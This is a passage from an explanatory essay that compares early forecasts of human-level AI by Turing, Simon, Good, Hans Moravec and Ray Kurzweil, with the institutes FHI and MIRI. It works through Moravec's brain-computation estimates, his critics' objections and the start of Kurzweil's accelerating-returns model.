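# Early forecasts of human-level AI: Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil, the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI compared

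## What the forecasters tried to date, and who they were

A timeline forecast in artificial intelligence (AI) is a prediction of when machines will reach a particular level of ability. The level that has drawn the most attention is human-level AI, meaning a machine whose abilities are comparable to a person's across the full range of tasks, not only in one game or trade. Between the 1970s and the 2010s, most of the serious attempts to predict when it would arrive came from two individuals and two institutes: the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2015) named these four, among others, as earlier work that AI Impacts, the research group behind later surveys of AI researchers,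 had built on. Muehlhauser had directed MIRI, so the list is an insider's, but no other body of forecasting from those decades is comparable in volume.

### The parts of a forecast

Readers who agree with a forecast like "AI by 2040" may be agreeing with quite different claims, because the phrase specifies little besides a date.

The columnist has not said how capable the AI would be. One reader may picture a program that converses well, another a machine that can do any desk job, and a third a machine that can also fix a boiler and set a broken arm. The columnist would also need to specify the cost, because a machine that matches an accountant at a thousand times the salary meets some definitions of human-level AI but puts no accountant out of work.

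The columnist's phrase also gives no probability. A forecaster who thinks human-level AI is 50 per cent likely by 2040 and one who thinks it is 90 per cent likely could both use the phrase, though the first sees a fair chance of a much longer wait. Careful forecasters therefore give several dates, commonly the years by which they think the chance reaches 10, 50 and 90 per cent.

A forecaster may also assume that nothing interrupts progress, although a war, an economic collapse or a legal ban could stop research for decades. Suppose the columnist gives a 50 per cent chance by 2040 if research continues undisturbed, and a 20 per cent chance of an interruption long enough to rule the machine out by then. The overall chance is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. Respondents to FHI's best-known survey were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", as Muehlhauser quotes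 it, so their dates are earlier than those of a forecast that allowed for interruptions.

With every part filled in, the columnist's sentence might read: "If no war, collapse or ban halts research, there is a 50 per cent chance that by the end of 2040 a machine will exist that can do any desk job as well as a typical employee and at no greater cost." Readers can use later events to judge how good such a forecast was, but few published forecasts are this complete.

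### Turing, Simon and Good

Later forecasters defined themselves against the predictions of the 1950s and 1960s, which show how the missing parts affect a forecast's reputation. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed an "imitation game", later called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing believed that "in about fifty years' time" computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. The 70 per cent is a pass mark, which the machine meets by fooling at least three interrogators in ten. It is not a measure of Turing's confidence in the date, for which he gave no probability. He offered the prediction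 as a conjecture because he thought conjectures suggest useful lines of research. The test also sets a modest level of ability, since five minutes of typed conversation with an average questioner is far from doing somebody's job.

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, was bolder. In a 1957 talk he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years; it took forty, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In his most quoted line, from a 1960 book chapter, he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, reprints the surrounding passage and doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing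 with customers face to face. The economist Richard Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, also reads the chapter, which was about the business firm of 1985, as a study of how people and computers would divide work, and thinks its predictions have held up remarkably well.

That defence is only half convincing. Comparative advantage depends on who is relatively better at a task, so people would keep some jobs even if machines could do every one of them. A lawyer who types faster than the secretary, for example, still does well to leave the typing to the secretary. But Simon himself separated what was technologically possible, which included the twenty-year claim, from what was economic, which included the surviving human jobs. His economic forecast may have held up, but the technological one, as he worded it, was wrong by 1980.

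The statistician I. J. Good came closest to a complete forecast, giving a level, a date and a rough probability, and omitting only a condition about interruptions. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a level well above the human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued that it could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build the first such machine within the twentieth century.

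Good also made more than one forecast, and Muehlhauser collected them. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain, if it came within a century at all, would take twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected the ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. His central date had become about fifteen years later in little more than a decade. He did better at predicting the method, as he expected the machine to rely on a very large artificial neural network working in parallel and learning by reinforcement.

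Some of the evidence for this early optimism is poor. *Life* magazine in 1970 quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying this. Nor did everyone share the optimism. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. By the mid-1970s the field could see that its early hopes had failed, and on Muehlhauser's reading of its histories, few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. A later search by contractors working with MIRI found only three published forecasts by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. It missed at least one, by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff in 1985. The three it found each rest on a calculation about computing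 power, unlike the predictions of Turing and Simon.

### Measuring computing power

The simplest measure of a computer's speed is the number of elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, it performs per second. Moravec counted in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. According to his *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the first Macintosh, of 1984, ran at about half a MIPS, and the most powerful experimental supercomputers of 1998 ran at a few million. Other writers prefer FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, which count only arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. The two units measure different things, so any conversion between them is approximate. Katja Grace (2015) of AI Impacts used one in which 2.3 million MIPS equal about a trillion FLOPS.

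Price-performance, the amount of computing a fixed sum buys, matters more for forecasting than speed. The supercomputers Moravec considered cost tens of millions of dollars each, and he thought nobody would spend that much on imitating one person when millions of real people were available. He therefore plotted MIPS per 1,000 dollars for machines going back to 1900. The figure rose about a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, doubling every four years, and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, doubling every two years. Moravec put the doubling time at 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s.

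Moore's law is narrower than this trend, though popular accounts often equate the two. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he lengthened the interval to two years. This was a pattern in chip manufacturing, not a law of nature. Moravec's curve begins with mechanical calculators, half a century before the first chips. A forecaster can therefore expect price-performance to keep rising after Moore's law fails, if another technology replaces the chip, but can also doubt that one will.

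### Two ways of reaching a date

Hardware extrapolation turns such a trend into a forecast. The forecaster estimates how many operations per second the human brain performs, or how many a computer would need to do the same work, and chooses a price at which such a computer would be worth using. The forecaster then extends the price-performance trend to the date when that price buys the required power. If the required power is G times what the same money buys today, and price-performance doubles every T years, the wait is T × log₂ G years. A millionfold gap takes about twenty doublings, which is forty years if each doubling takes two years and twenty if each takes one.

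Much of the method's appeal is that the date depends only on the logarithm of the brain's estimated computing power. A forecaster who underestimates that power by a factor of 1,000 gets the date wrong by only ten doublings, or ten or twenty years at the rates Moravec reported. Errors in the doubling time matter more, because the whole wait grows or shrinks in proportion to it.

The calculation, though, gives a date only for a sufficiently powerful computer, which somebody must still know how to program. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, held that the growth of computing power determines how soon intelligent machines arrive, with the software coming soon after the hardware. Kurzweil, in *The Virtual Thomas Edison*, expected scientists to get the software by working out how the brain functions and copying its design. Neither assumption follows from the hardware trend, so a reader can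 accept every figure in the calculation and still reject the forecast date for human-level AI.

In expert elicitation, the forecaster asks selected people for dates or probabilities instead of reasoning from the brain, and summarises the answers, usually by the median, the middle answer in the group. In the earliest known survey, in 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27 per cent expected this within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later. Michie does not seem to have asked them how sure they were. Muehlhauser knew of no further survey until 2005.

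Experts can consider things that computing trends don't capture, such as how hard the unsolved problems look to people working on them. But they rarely show their reasoning, and survey results depend on who is asked and who replies, and can change with the wording of the question. The two methods also don't provide fully independent evidence. Moravec's and Kurzweil's calculations were widely known, and Muehlhauser suspected that they had shaped many of the expert opinions that later seemed to confirm them.

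### The forecasters

Moravec worked on robot vision at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. He came to the question with a practical interest in how much computing a machine needs to see, and he returned to it in articles and books for some thirty years. Kurzweil became known for his reading machines for blind people and his music synthesizers, then reached a far larger public than any other forecaster through books on the future of technology, including *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Both men based their forecasts mainly on extrapolating trends in computer hardware.

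The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 as a research centre for large-scale questions about humanity's prospects, and it closed in April 2024. Its researchers used both methods, estimating what it would take to simulate a scanned human brain on a computer and also polling experts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. Some of its papers carry both names, including *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues. That paper begins from Good's intelligence explosion and gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from it. For both MIRI and FHI, dates were secondary to the dangers of advanced AI. Both also had small budgets, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy put at about 1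 million dollars a year each in the mid-2010s.

Several of the texts the institutes are remembered for were written before the institutes existed. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* (2015) includes a calculation that Yudkowsky published in 1996, four years before he had an institute, and Bostrom's paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* from 1997, eight years before FHI. Both relied on hardware extrapolation, which was already a familiar method. Good used an early form of this argument in 1965, when he estimated that simulating every neuron in a brain, at ten dollars each, might cost a hundred billion dollars. In a 1978 essay, Moravec estimated that cheap hardware equal to the brain was only ten years away.

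## Hans Moravec: from the retina to the whole brain

Moravec kept revising that estimate, and between the mid-1970s and the late 1990s his date for hardware equal to the brain moved from the 1980s to the 2020s. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, traced these estimates back to the early 1970s, when he was programming a PDP-10 mainframe to judge distances from pairs of camera images. The computer was far too slow to keep up with the images. Depth perception is a small part of what a nervous system does, so he concluded that the field's computers must be enormously less powerful than a whole brain.

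### A million-fold gap

Moravec first tried to measure the shortfall by comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits. He estimated about 10¹² operations per second for the brain and about 10⁶ (1 MIPS) for the computers that AI researchers used. Intel had begun to make single-chip computers, and in 1974 Moravec thought engineers might connect a million of them. He recalled that this would have taken about ten years and a few billion dollars, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. By the end of the 1970s no such programme was in sight. He then thought a supercomputer could reach the required power in about twenty years if people put as much effort into it as the weapons laboratories put into their work.

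In the essays he wrote at the time, Moravec gave more detail and was more optimistic about money. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he estimated in two ways that computers were about a million times too slow. One estimate started from vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, the eye takes in about ten images a second, and the visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as picking out an edge. Multiplying these figures gives 10 billion simple operations per second. A carefully written PDP-10 program needed 160 seconds to apply one such operation to a picture of a million points, so the computer was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec then divided this figure by ten, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of the picture.

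Moravec's other method measured how fast the brain's state can change, regardless of what the brain does. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not and able to switch once a millisecond, which gives 40 trillion bits per second. A similar calculation for the PDP-10 gave at most about 10 million bits per second. The ratio of brain to computer is therefore about four million for the whole brain, compared with 160,000 for vision alone. Moravec settled on a round figure of one million.

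He next asked when that much computing would be affordable. The price of a transistor, adjusted for gains in speed and reliability, had fallen tenfold every five years. Moravec expected a hundredfold fall in the next five years, as manufacturers began putting processors into cars and washing machines, and a tenfold fall in the five years after that. A thousand dollars already bought a small computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10. A million dollars therefore bought a thousand of them, and after a thousandfold fall in price it would buy the equivalent of the million he needed. At the earlier rate, the same fall would have taken fifteen years. His ten-year forecast depended on a sharp fall in prices that had already happened with transistor radios but was only beginning with computers.

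All this concerned hardware, but in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) Moravec also forecast when machines would think as well as people. If software development kept pace, the first such machines would appear in ten years, and fifteen years after that they would cost about as much as a pocket calculator. He had two reasons for thinking that software would not delay progress. First, intelligence had evolved both in vertebrates and in the line that led to octopuses and squid, which suggested to him that it is easier to build than people assume. Second, the history of aviation suggested that "with enough power anything will fly". Inventors with weak engines had found flight "heartbreakingly difficult", whereas those with strong engines could get a crude aeroplane into the air and improve it afterwards.

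### John McCarthy's objections

Moravec's adviser at Stanford, John McCarthy, was one of the founders of AI research and rejected Moravec's central argument. McCarthy held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked ideas. Moravec recalled the joke that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times faster, a thousand times the speedup Moravec had asked for. He also rejected the appeal to biology, arguing that evolution cannot reach every design an engineer could, so the fact that animals think with networks of neurons does not show that a machine should.

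McCarthy's best objection used Moravec's own arithmetic. Moravec had written that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems" and that only slow machines made them impractical. McCarthy called this "simply false" and proposed a test. If a PDP-10 takes 160 seconds to apply one simple operation to a picture, and human vision applies about a thousand such operations, the computer should need 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, to process one picture as fully as a person does. A newer model would need about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If his claim were true, he should have been able to demonstrate a program that saw as well as a person, only very slowly, but he had no such program.

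A computer may be unable to do a job because it is too slow or because nobody knows how to program it, and only the first is a shortage of hardware. Moravec kept his sentence about brute force in the 1978 version of the essay, but he also described his own research there, which partly answers McCarthy. His program for steering a vehicle by television camera took several minutes to process each frame, and a change to the program often showed its effect only after tens of frames. He could not reasonably try an idea that made the program ten or a hundred times slower, because each trial would have taken days or weeks. On this account, slow computers delay AI because they keep researchers from finding the right program, even if a slow computer could run that program once it was written. This is a better argument than the original, and McCarthy had already allowed that the shortest path to AI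 might well include the millionfold increase. But the argument does not include an estimate of how many trials it will take to find the program, so it cannot give a date for AI.

### *Mind Children* and the year 2010

By the mid-1980s Moravec thought even an AI supercomputer was unlikely, and he reworked his figures for a book. This time he started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that it performs 10⁹ operations per second, then scaled up by the number of neurons to get 10¹³ for the whole brain, ten times his 1970s estimate.

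In *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988), he projected that if prices kept falling at the same rate, this much computing would be available in a 10-million-dollar supercomputer before 2010 and in a 1,000-dollar personal computer by 2030. Both dates come from one trend, in which price-performance doubles every 18 months. Over twenty years, that is 13.3 doublings, enough to reduce the price by a factor of 10,000. The personal computer would also need about 100 terabits of memory, according to *Review Of Mind Children By Hans Moravec* (2025). In 2004, Moravec recalled his forecast slightly inaccurately, giving a price of 10,000 dollars and a date of "about 2020 or 2030".

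The book's date of about 2010 is for the computing power "required for a humanlike computer", and it depends on the trend continuing. Moravec gave later dates for the abilities of machines. He expected human equivalence within forty years, or by about 2028. The book opens, as Kirkus Reviews (1988) quoted it, with "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years", which points to about 2038. Some later readers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky in a 2021 critique, have taken the book to predict human-level AI for about 2010, which would make the forecast a plain failure, but the book does not support that reading.

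The strongest argument for dating Moravec's forecast to 2010 is that he thought computing power set the pace of AI, so human-level AI should have come soon after a powerful enough supercomputer. But he was thinking of the computing power available to most researchers, who did not have $10 million machines. "Human equivalence" in forty years could mean a machine as intelligent as a person, or only a personal computer with enough power to be one. People who have reread the book disagree about which he meant, but both readings put the date near 2030.

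### The 1998 calculation

Ten years later Moravec repeated the calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, which explains his method most clearly. He chose the retina because biologists understood it better than almost any other part of the nervous system, and because roboticists had written programs that did a similar job. He could therefore measure how much computing the job takes without first estimating how much computing a single neuron does.

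The human retina, as Moravec described it, contains about 100 million neurons and sends its results to the brain along the million fibres of the optic nerve. Each fibre carries a signal about one small patch of the image, indicating whether the light differs across the patch (an edge) or changes over time (motion). The retina does this for about ten images a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement. The retina's work is therefore worth

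100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 times a second = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of it computes as much per unit of volume, the whole brain is worth

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100,000,000 MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The figure for the retina is the same as in 1988. The total for the whole brain rose tenfold because Moravec now scaled by volume, since neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He reasoned that growing one large neuron takes the same resources as growing two small ones of the same total size, so evolution should have packed as much computation as possible into each unit of volume, whatever the number of cells. He suggested that a neuron with ten thousand connections might do the work of fifty neurons with fifty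 connections each.

Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS allows 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He thought this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He assumed instead that efficient programs would reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons achieves together, just as a vision program detects edges without imitating the cells of the eye.

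Moravec's estimate therefore depends on whether the retina is typical of the brain. Anders Sandberg, who later worked on brain emulation at FHI, doubted that it was in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), which the journal published alongside the article. The retina is flat, repetitive and highly specialised, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute far more. Sandberg divided the cortex into about 10⁸ columns of some 100 neurons, with each column connected to about 1 per cent of the others, which gives 10¹⁴ connections. If each connection carries 100 signals a second and each signal takes one instruction, the cortex would need 10¹⁶ instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure for the whole brain.

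Moravec replied that he would gladly use another part of the brain if he had a program to compare it with. He thought an estimate based on the retina could be wrong in either direction. Evolution may have made the retina unusually efficient because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin, in which case his figure for the brain is too high. But evolution may have found better designs for brain tissue that need not be transparent, in which case the figure is too low. He gave little weight to counting signals, because the same result can take many signals or few depending on how the tissue is organised. These points are reasonable, but his estimate still rests on a sample of one hundred-thousandth of the brain.

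### Two cross-checks

Moravec thought computer chess supported his figure of 100 million MIPS for the human brain. In its 1997 match against Kasparov, Deep Blue used specialised chips to examine 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so a general-purpose computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to keep up, roughly 1/30 of Moravec's figure. Deep Blue and Kasparov were about equally strong, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov, whose brain had not evolved for chess, could apply it to the game with an efficiency of 1/30.

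This is weak evidence, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. Moravec obtained the 1/30 by dividing Deep Blue's power by his own estimate of the brain's, so it can support that estimate only if there is a separate reason to expect a number near 1/30. Sandberg's figure for the cortex would imply an efficiency of about 1/3,000, and anyone who thinks human brains are badly suited to chess could find that just as plausible. The comparison also assumes that a given amount of computing produces the same quality of chess in both players, but Deep Blue relied on raw speed, and its designers had not tried to make it think as people do.

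The other check concerned memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion connections stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for every MIPS. Computers had kept to about the same ratio throughout their history, and Moravec was pleased to find it in nervous systems as well. But he explained that computers have this ratio because customers won't pay for a processor too fast for its memory to keep supplied with data, or for more memory than the processor can get through in a second or so. Because the ratio in computers reflects what buyers find convenient, it is poor evidence about the speed of neurons.

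### From computing power to a date

Moravec concluded that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. AI researchers in 1998 typically had about 500 MIPS, so they needed a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings. If computing power doubles every 12 months, they would reach 100 million MIPS around 2016. At 18 months per doubling, they would reach it around 2024, and at 24 months, around 2033. The table gives the same calculation for three estimates of the brain's computing power. The lowest comes from multiplying Moravec's retina figure by about 1,000, the ratio of neurons in the brain to neurons in the retina.

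| Estimate of the brain's power | Doublings needed from 500 MIPS | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million MIPS (retina scaled by neurons) | 11.0 | 2009 | 2014 | 2020 |
| 100 million MIPS (Moravec, scaled by volume) | 17.6 | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| 10 billion MIPS (Sandberg, from connections) | 24.3 | 2022 | 2034 | 2047 |

A hundredfold difference in estimates of the brain's computing power changes the forecast date by about ten years at the middle rate. Moravec had observed doubling times of both one year and two years within his lifetime, and with his preferred estimate, those two rates give dates 17 years apart.

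The starting point is also a little generous, because Moravec's target was a 1,000-dollar machine and the 500-MIPS machines cost more. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec (1999) cited a new 1,600-dollar Apple laptop that achieved somewhat more than 500 MIPS. At that price, 1,000 dollars bought a little over 300 MIPS, so reaching the target would take about two-thirds of a doubling more, or another 8 to 16 months.

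"Before 2030" was nonetheless a cautious date by Moravec's own figures, since with yearly doubling the hardware would have arrived by about 2016. He also expected existing manufacturing methods to yield chips of more than 100,000 MIPS within about a decade. Even if each doubling after that took 26 months, the remaining thousandfold increase would be complete by 2030.

Many engineers expected the trend to stop altogether, and Moravec answered them mostly with history. In the mid-1970s, experts had warned that chips were near their limit, with features only slightly larger than the wavelength of the light used to make them. Manufacturers switched to shorter wavelengths, lowered voltages and improved insulation, and progress sped up. He thought the similar warnings of 1996 would also prove wrong, because new kinds of component, such as transistors that control single electrons, were already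 working in laboratories. But the fact that experts had underestimated the industry once doesn't prove that a replacement will be ready every time. Moravec was relying on the industry's ingenuity when he expressed confidence that "there is a way" wherever the money is sufficient.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

Computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but AI had little to show for it, which gave sceptics a fair reason to doubt that hardware sets the pace of AI. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, answered that AI programs had received almost none of that growth. In the mid-1960s, when American defence funding was lavish, AI laboratories worked on 10-million-dollar machines. They used million-dollar machines in the 1970s, 100,000-dollar minicomputers in the early 1980s and 10,000-dollar workstations later in that decade. Each generation was cheaper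 than the last but not much faster, so a typical program still ran at about 1 MIPS, which Moravec compared to the brainpower of an insect.

By 1990 a personal computer with 1 MIPS cost 1,000 dollars, and laboratories had no reason to buy anything cheaper. As prices fell further, they bought more powerful machines instead, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Moravec noted that programs then became able to read unusual typefaces and transcribe continuous speech, and that in 1996 a program running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. In his own field, robot vision, 1 MIPS had been enough to follow a white line and 100 MIPS enough to follow a road. He compared this with chess, where computer companies had lent programmers their best machines for the publicity, and programs had improved steadily through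 the decades when the rest of AI stalled.

In the published commentary, the economist Robin Hanson argued that if progress depends on the computer a typical researcher has, a funder could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depends on the best computer any researcher has, Moravec needed to show that no AI laboratory had used a computer much faster than 1 MIPS before 1990. Hanson thought some had, with a parallel supercomputer called the Connection Machine.

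Moravec had used that computer himself. A few AI laboratories had received one, but they barely used it because it was so awkward to program. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running his robot software on a model with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, while the computer on his desk gave 20. He estimated that pooling resources by giving all the equipment to 1 per cent of the laboratories would have put them about seven years ahead, but that the political fallout would have cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson replied that by Moravec's logic this would still have been worthwhile, since each of the chosen laboratories would have had more computing than before.

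Moravec illustrated this with a small model. In it, a researcher costs 100,000 dollars a year, and so does a workstation with support. A thousand researchers start with 100 MIPS each, and the cost of computing halves every year. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, so they get there in year 20. If the funder keeps only 125 researchers and gives each of them eight times the power, the machine could be ready in year 17. Ten researchers on 10-million-dollar supercomputers would have enough power in year 14. But Moravec wrote that many advances come by luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets", and he did not believe that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time.

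With that remark, Moravec conceded that the date depended partly on the number of researchers, which his model did not include. Hanson asked him to add an equation for how fast successful trials accumulate with a given number of researchers and amount of computing. Nobody in the exchange could supply one. Without it, the model gives the year in which the hardware is sufficient and assumes that the software is finished in the same year.

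Hanson also questioned the evidence from chess, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers, he said, had avoided those subjects because they thought computing power limited progress there. They had chosen areas where they thought the limit was how much a program knows, and faster machines would not necessarily speed progress there. Moravec answered that McCarthy and others had made "a giant mistake" in trying to capture only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether collecting that knowledge might follow its own timetable.

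Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly received enormous computing power, but he thought computing was the limit at the time. For the other bottlenecks, he relied on an argument from evolution, which by his estimate had produced natural intelligence in no more than 10¹⁸ "survival experiments". He concluded that engineers should be able to do the same with a feasible amount of trial and error, and he expected a commercial robot industry to pay for it. Hanson had the stronger argument. Successes in fields that people had singled out as short of computing power don't show that every field is short of it, and "feasible" could mean ten years of engineering or a hundred.

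### The price of a mind

Moravec forecast human-level AI for the 2020s because he assumed that nobody would use a supercomputer to imitate one person, and that the necessary hardware would therefore have to cost only about 1,000 dollars. By his figures, the largest computers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power, and their successors ten years later would be more than powerful enough.

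The same paper contains a reason to doubt that requirement. Moravec observed that every animal has to learn for itself, whereas what one robot learns can be copied to others. He imagined large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, which would work through the training material once and pass the results to vast numbers of cheaper machines. The owner of an expensive computer could then spread its cost over every copy, so it would no longer make sense to compare that cost with one person's wage. Moravec did not draw this conclusion, and he continued to use the price of a single machine to judge when human-like AI would make economic sense.

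Dan Clemmensen, a computer systems architect who joined the commentary, disputed the price on different grounds. He guessed that a 20-dollar reprogrammable chip could replace each of Deep Blue's 256 chess processors, so less than 6,000 dollars of extra hardware would give a desktop computer Deep Blue's power for chess or for any other task that suited such chips. Moravec agreed that specialised hardware sometimes helps, but thought the advantage was usually short-lived because ordinary processors catch up. Motorola, for instance, was leaving part of the modem business because software could now do the work.

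### The flood and the later dates

Moravec described the order in which machines would overtake people by comparing human abilities to a landscape slowly flooded by computing power. Height stands for how well people do something, with arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The water had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier, when computers replaced human calculators and record clerks, and by 1998 it had reached the foothills. At that rate, he wrote, it would cover the peaks within another half century. People are best at seeing, moving and dealing with others because natural selection worked on those abilities for a very long time, and hardly at all on arithmetic. They therefore misjudge how hard tasks are for a machine, since what feels effortless to them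 can require the most computing.

On the half-century estimate, the last human advantages would disappear near 2048, some twenty years after Moravec expected the hardware to reach home computers. He expected software to follow hardware, but with a delay. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, a talk from 1995, he described four generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting about a decade and the first beginning in 2000, with machines surpassing people in about fifty years. In an interview that year, kept in a collection of predictions at Elon University, he said that by around 2040 there would be "no job that people can do better than robots". Moravec (1999), in *Robot*, expected machines to reach human intelligence by 2040 and to surpass it by 2050.

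These dates for minds moved far less than his early dates for hardware. *Mind Children* gave a date between 2028 and 2038, and his books and talks of the 1990s gave one between 2040 and 2050. According to the subheading of his December 1999 article on robots in *Scientific American*, computers executing 100 trillion instructions per second would "start rivaling human intelligence" by 2050. Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008) repeated the sentence with the same year and number of instructions.

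## Ray Kurzweil: a Turing test passed by 2029 and a singularity in 2045

Like Moravec, Kurzweil extrapolated hardware trends, but he expected machines to match human intelligence sooner, by 2029. He also forecast a much larger change, which he called the Singularity, for 2045. He based the two dates on different calculations, so a reader can accept one and reject the other.

### The dates in the books

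In his first book on the subject, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil expected machines to pass the Turing test between 2020 and 2070, according to a review at Prometheus Root. He recalled in a later magazine column that he had also predicted computers would pass "narrow" versions of the test, in which a machine matches people in a single field such as chess, within several years. He doubted that anyone could name the day of a full pass. In *Passing the Turing Test*, a chapter of the 1990 book, he invented a newspaper report in which even AI's best-known critic concedes defeat, then added that the real event would almost certainly not be covered that way.

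In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil narrowed the fifty-year range to a single year, 2029. The book describes the world at ten-year intervals, and in 2029 computers regularly pass seemingly valid Turing tests, although people still argue about whether machines equal humans in every respect. He expected the hardware earlier, with a 1,000-dollar computer as powerful as the brain arriving between 2020 and 2025, according to *'Human' machines*, a 1999 review in The Christian Science Monitor.

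Kurzweil kept 2029 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and added 2045 for the Singularity. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He had then kept the 2029 forecast for twenty-five years, although he changed several of the figures behind it. The forecast specifies a test and a year but no probability.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's main addition to Moravec's method was a theory of why computing keeps getting cheaper. Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that any evolutionary process speeds up because it uses the best products of each stage to create the next. For example, engineers use software running on current chips to design the next generation. As the results improve, people also spend more on the process, which speeds it up further. He applied this "law" to biological evolution as well as to technology.

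Moore's law covers only one technology, the integrated circuit. Kurzweil plotted computing speed per $1,000 for 49 machines from across the twentieth century and counted five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each improved slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it neared its limits, and engineers replaced it with another. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to come next.

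Moravec had drawn a similar curve and also expected new technologies to extend it. Kurzweil went further and predicted that the doubling time would keep shrinking. By his count, price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. In an interview with ACM Ubiquity (2006), he said he expected information technology to become a billion times more powerful in 25 years. Doubling every year for 25 years gives a factor of only 33 million, so the remaining factor of thirty has to come from faster doubling.

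He supported this with a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to spending times V, the growth rate rises as well. He called this "double" exponential growth and fitted a formula to the twentieth-century machines:

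log₁₀ C = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

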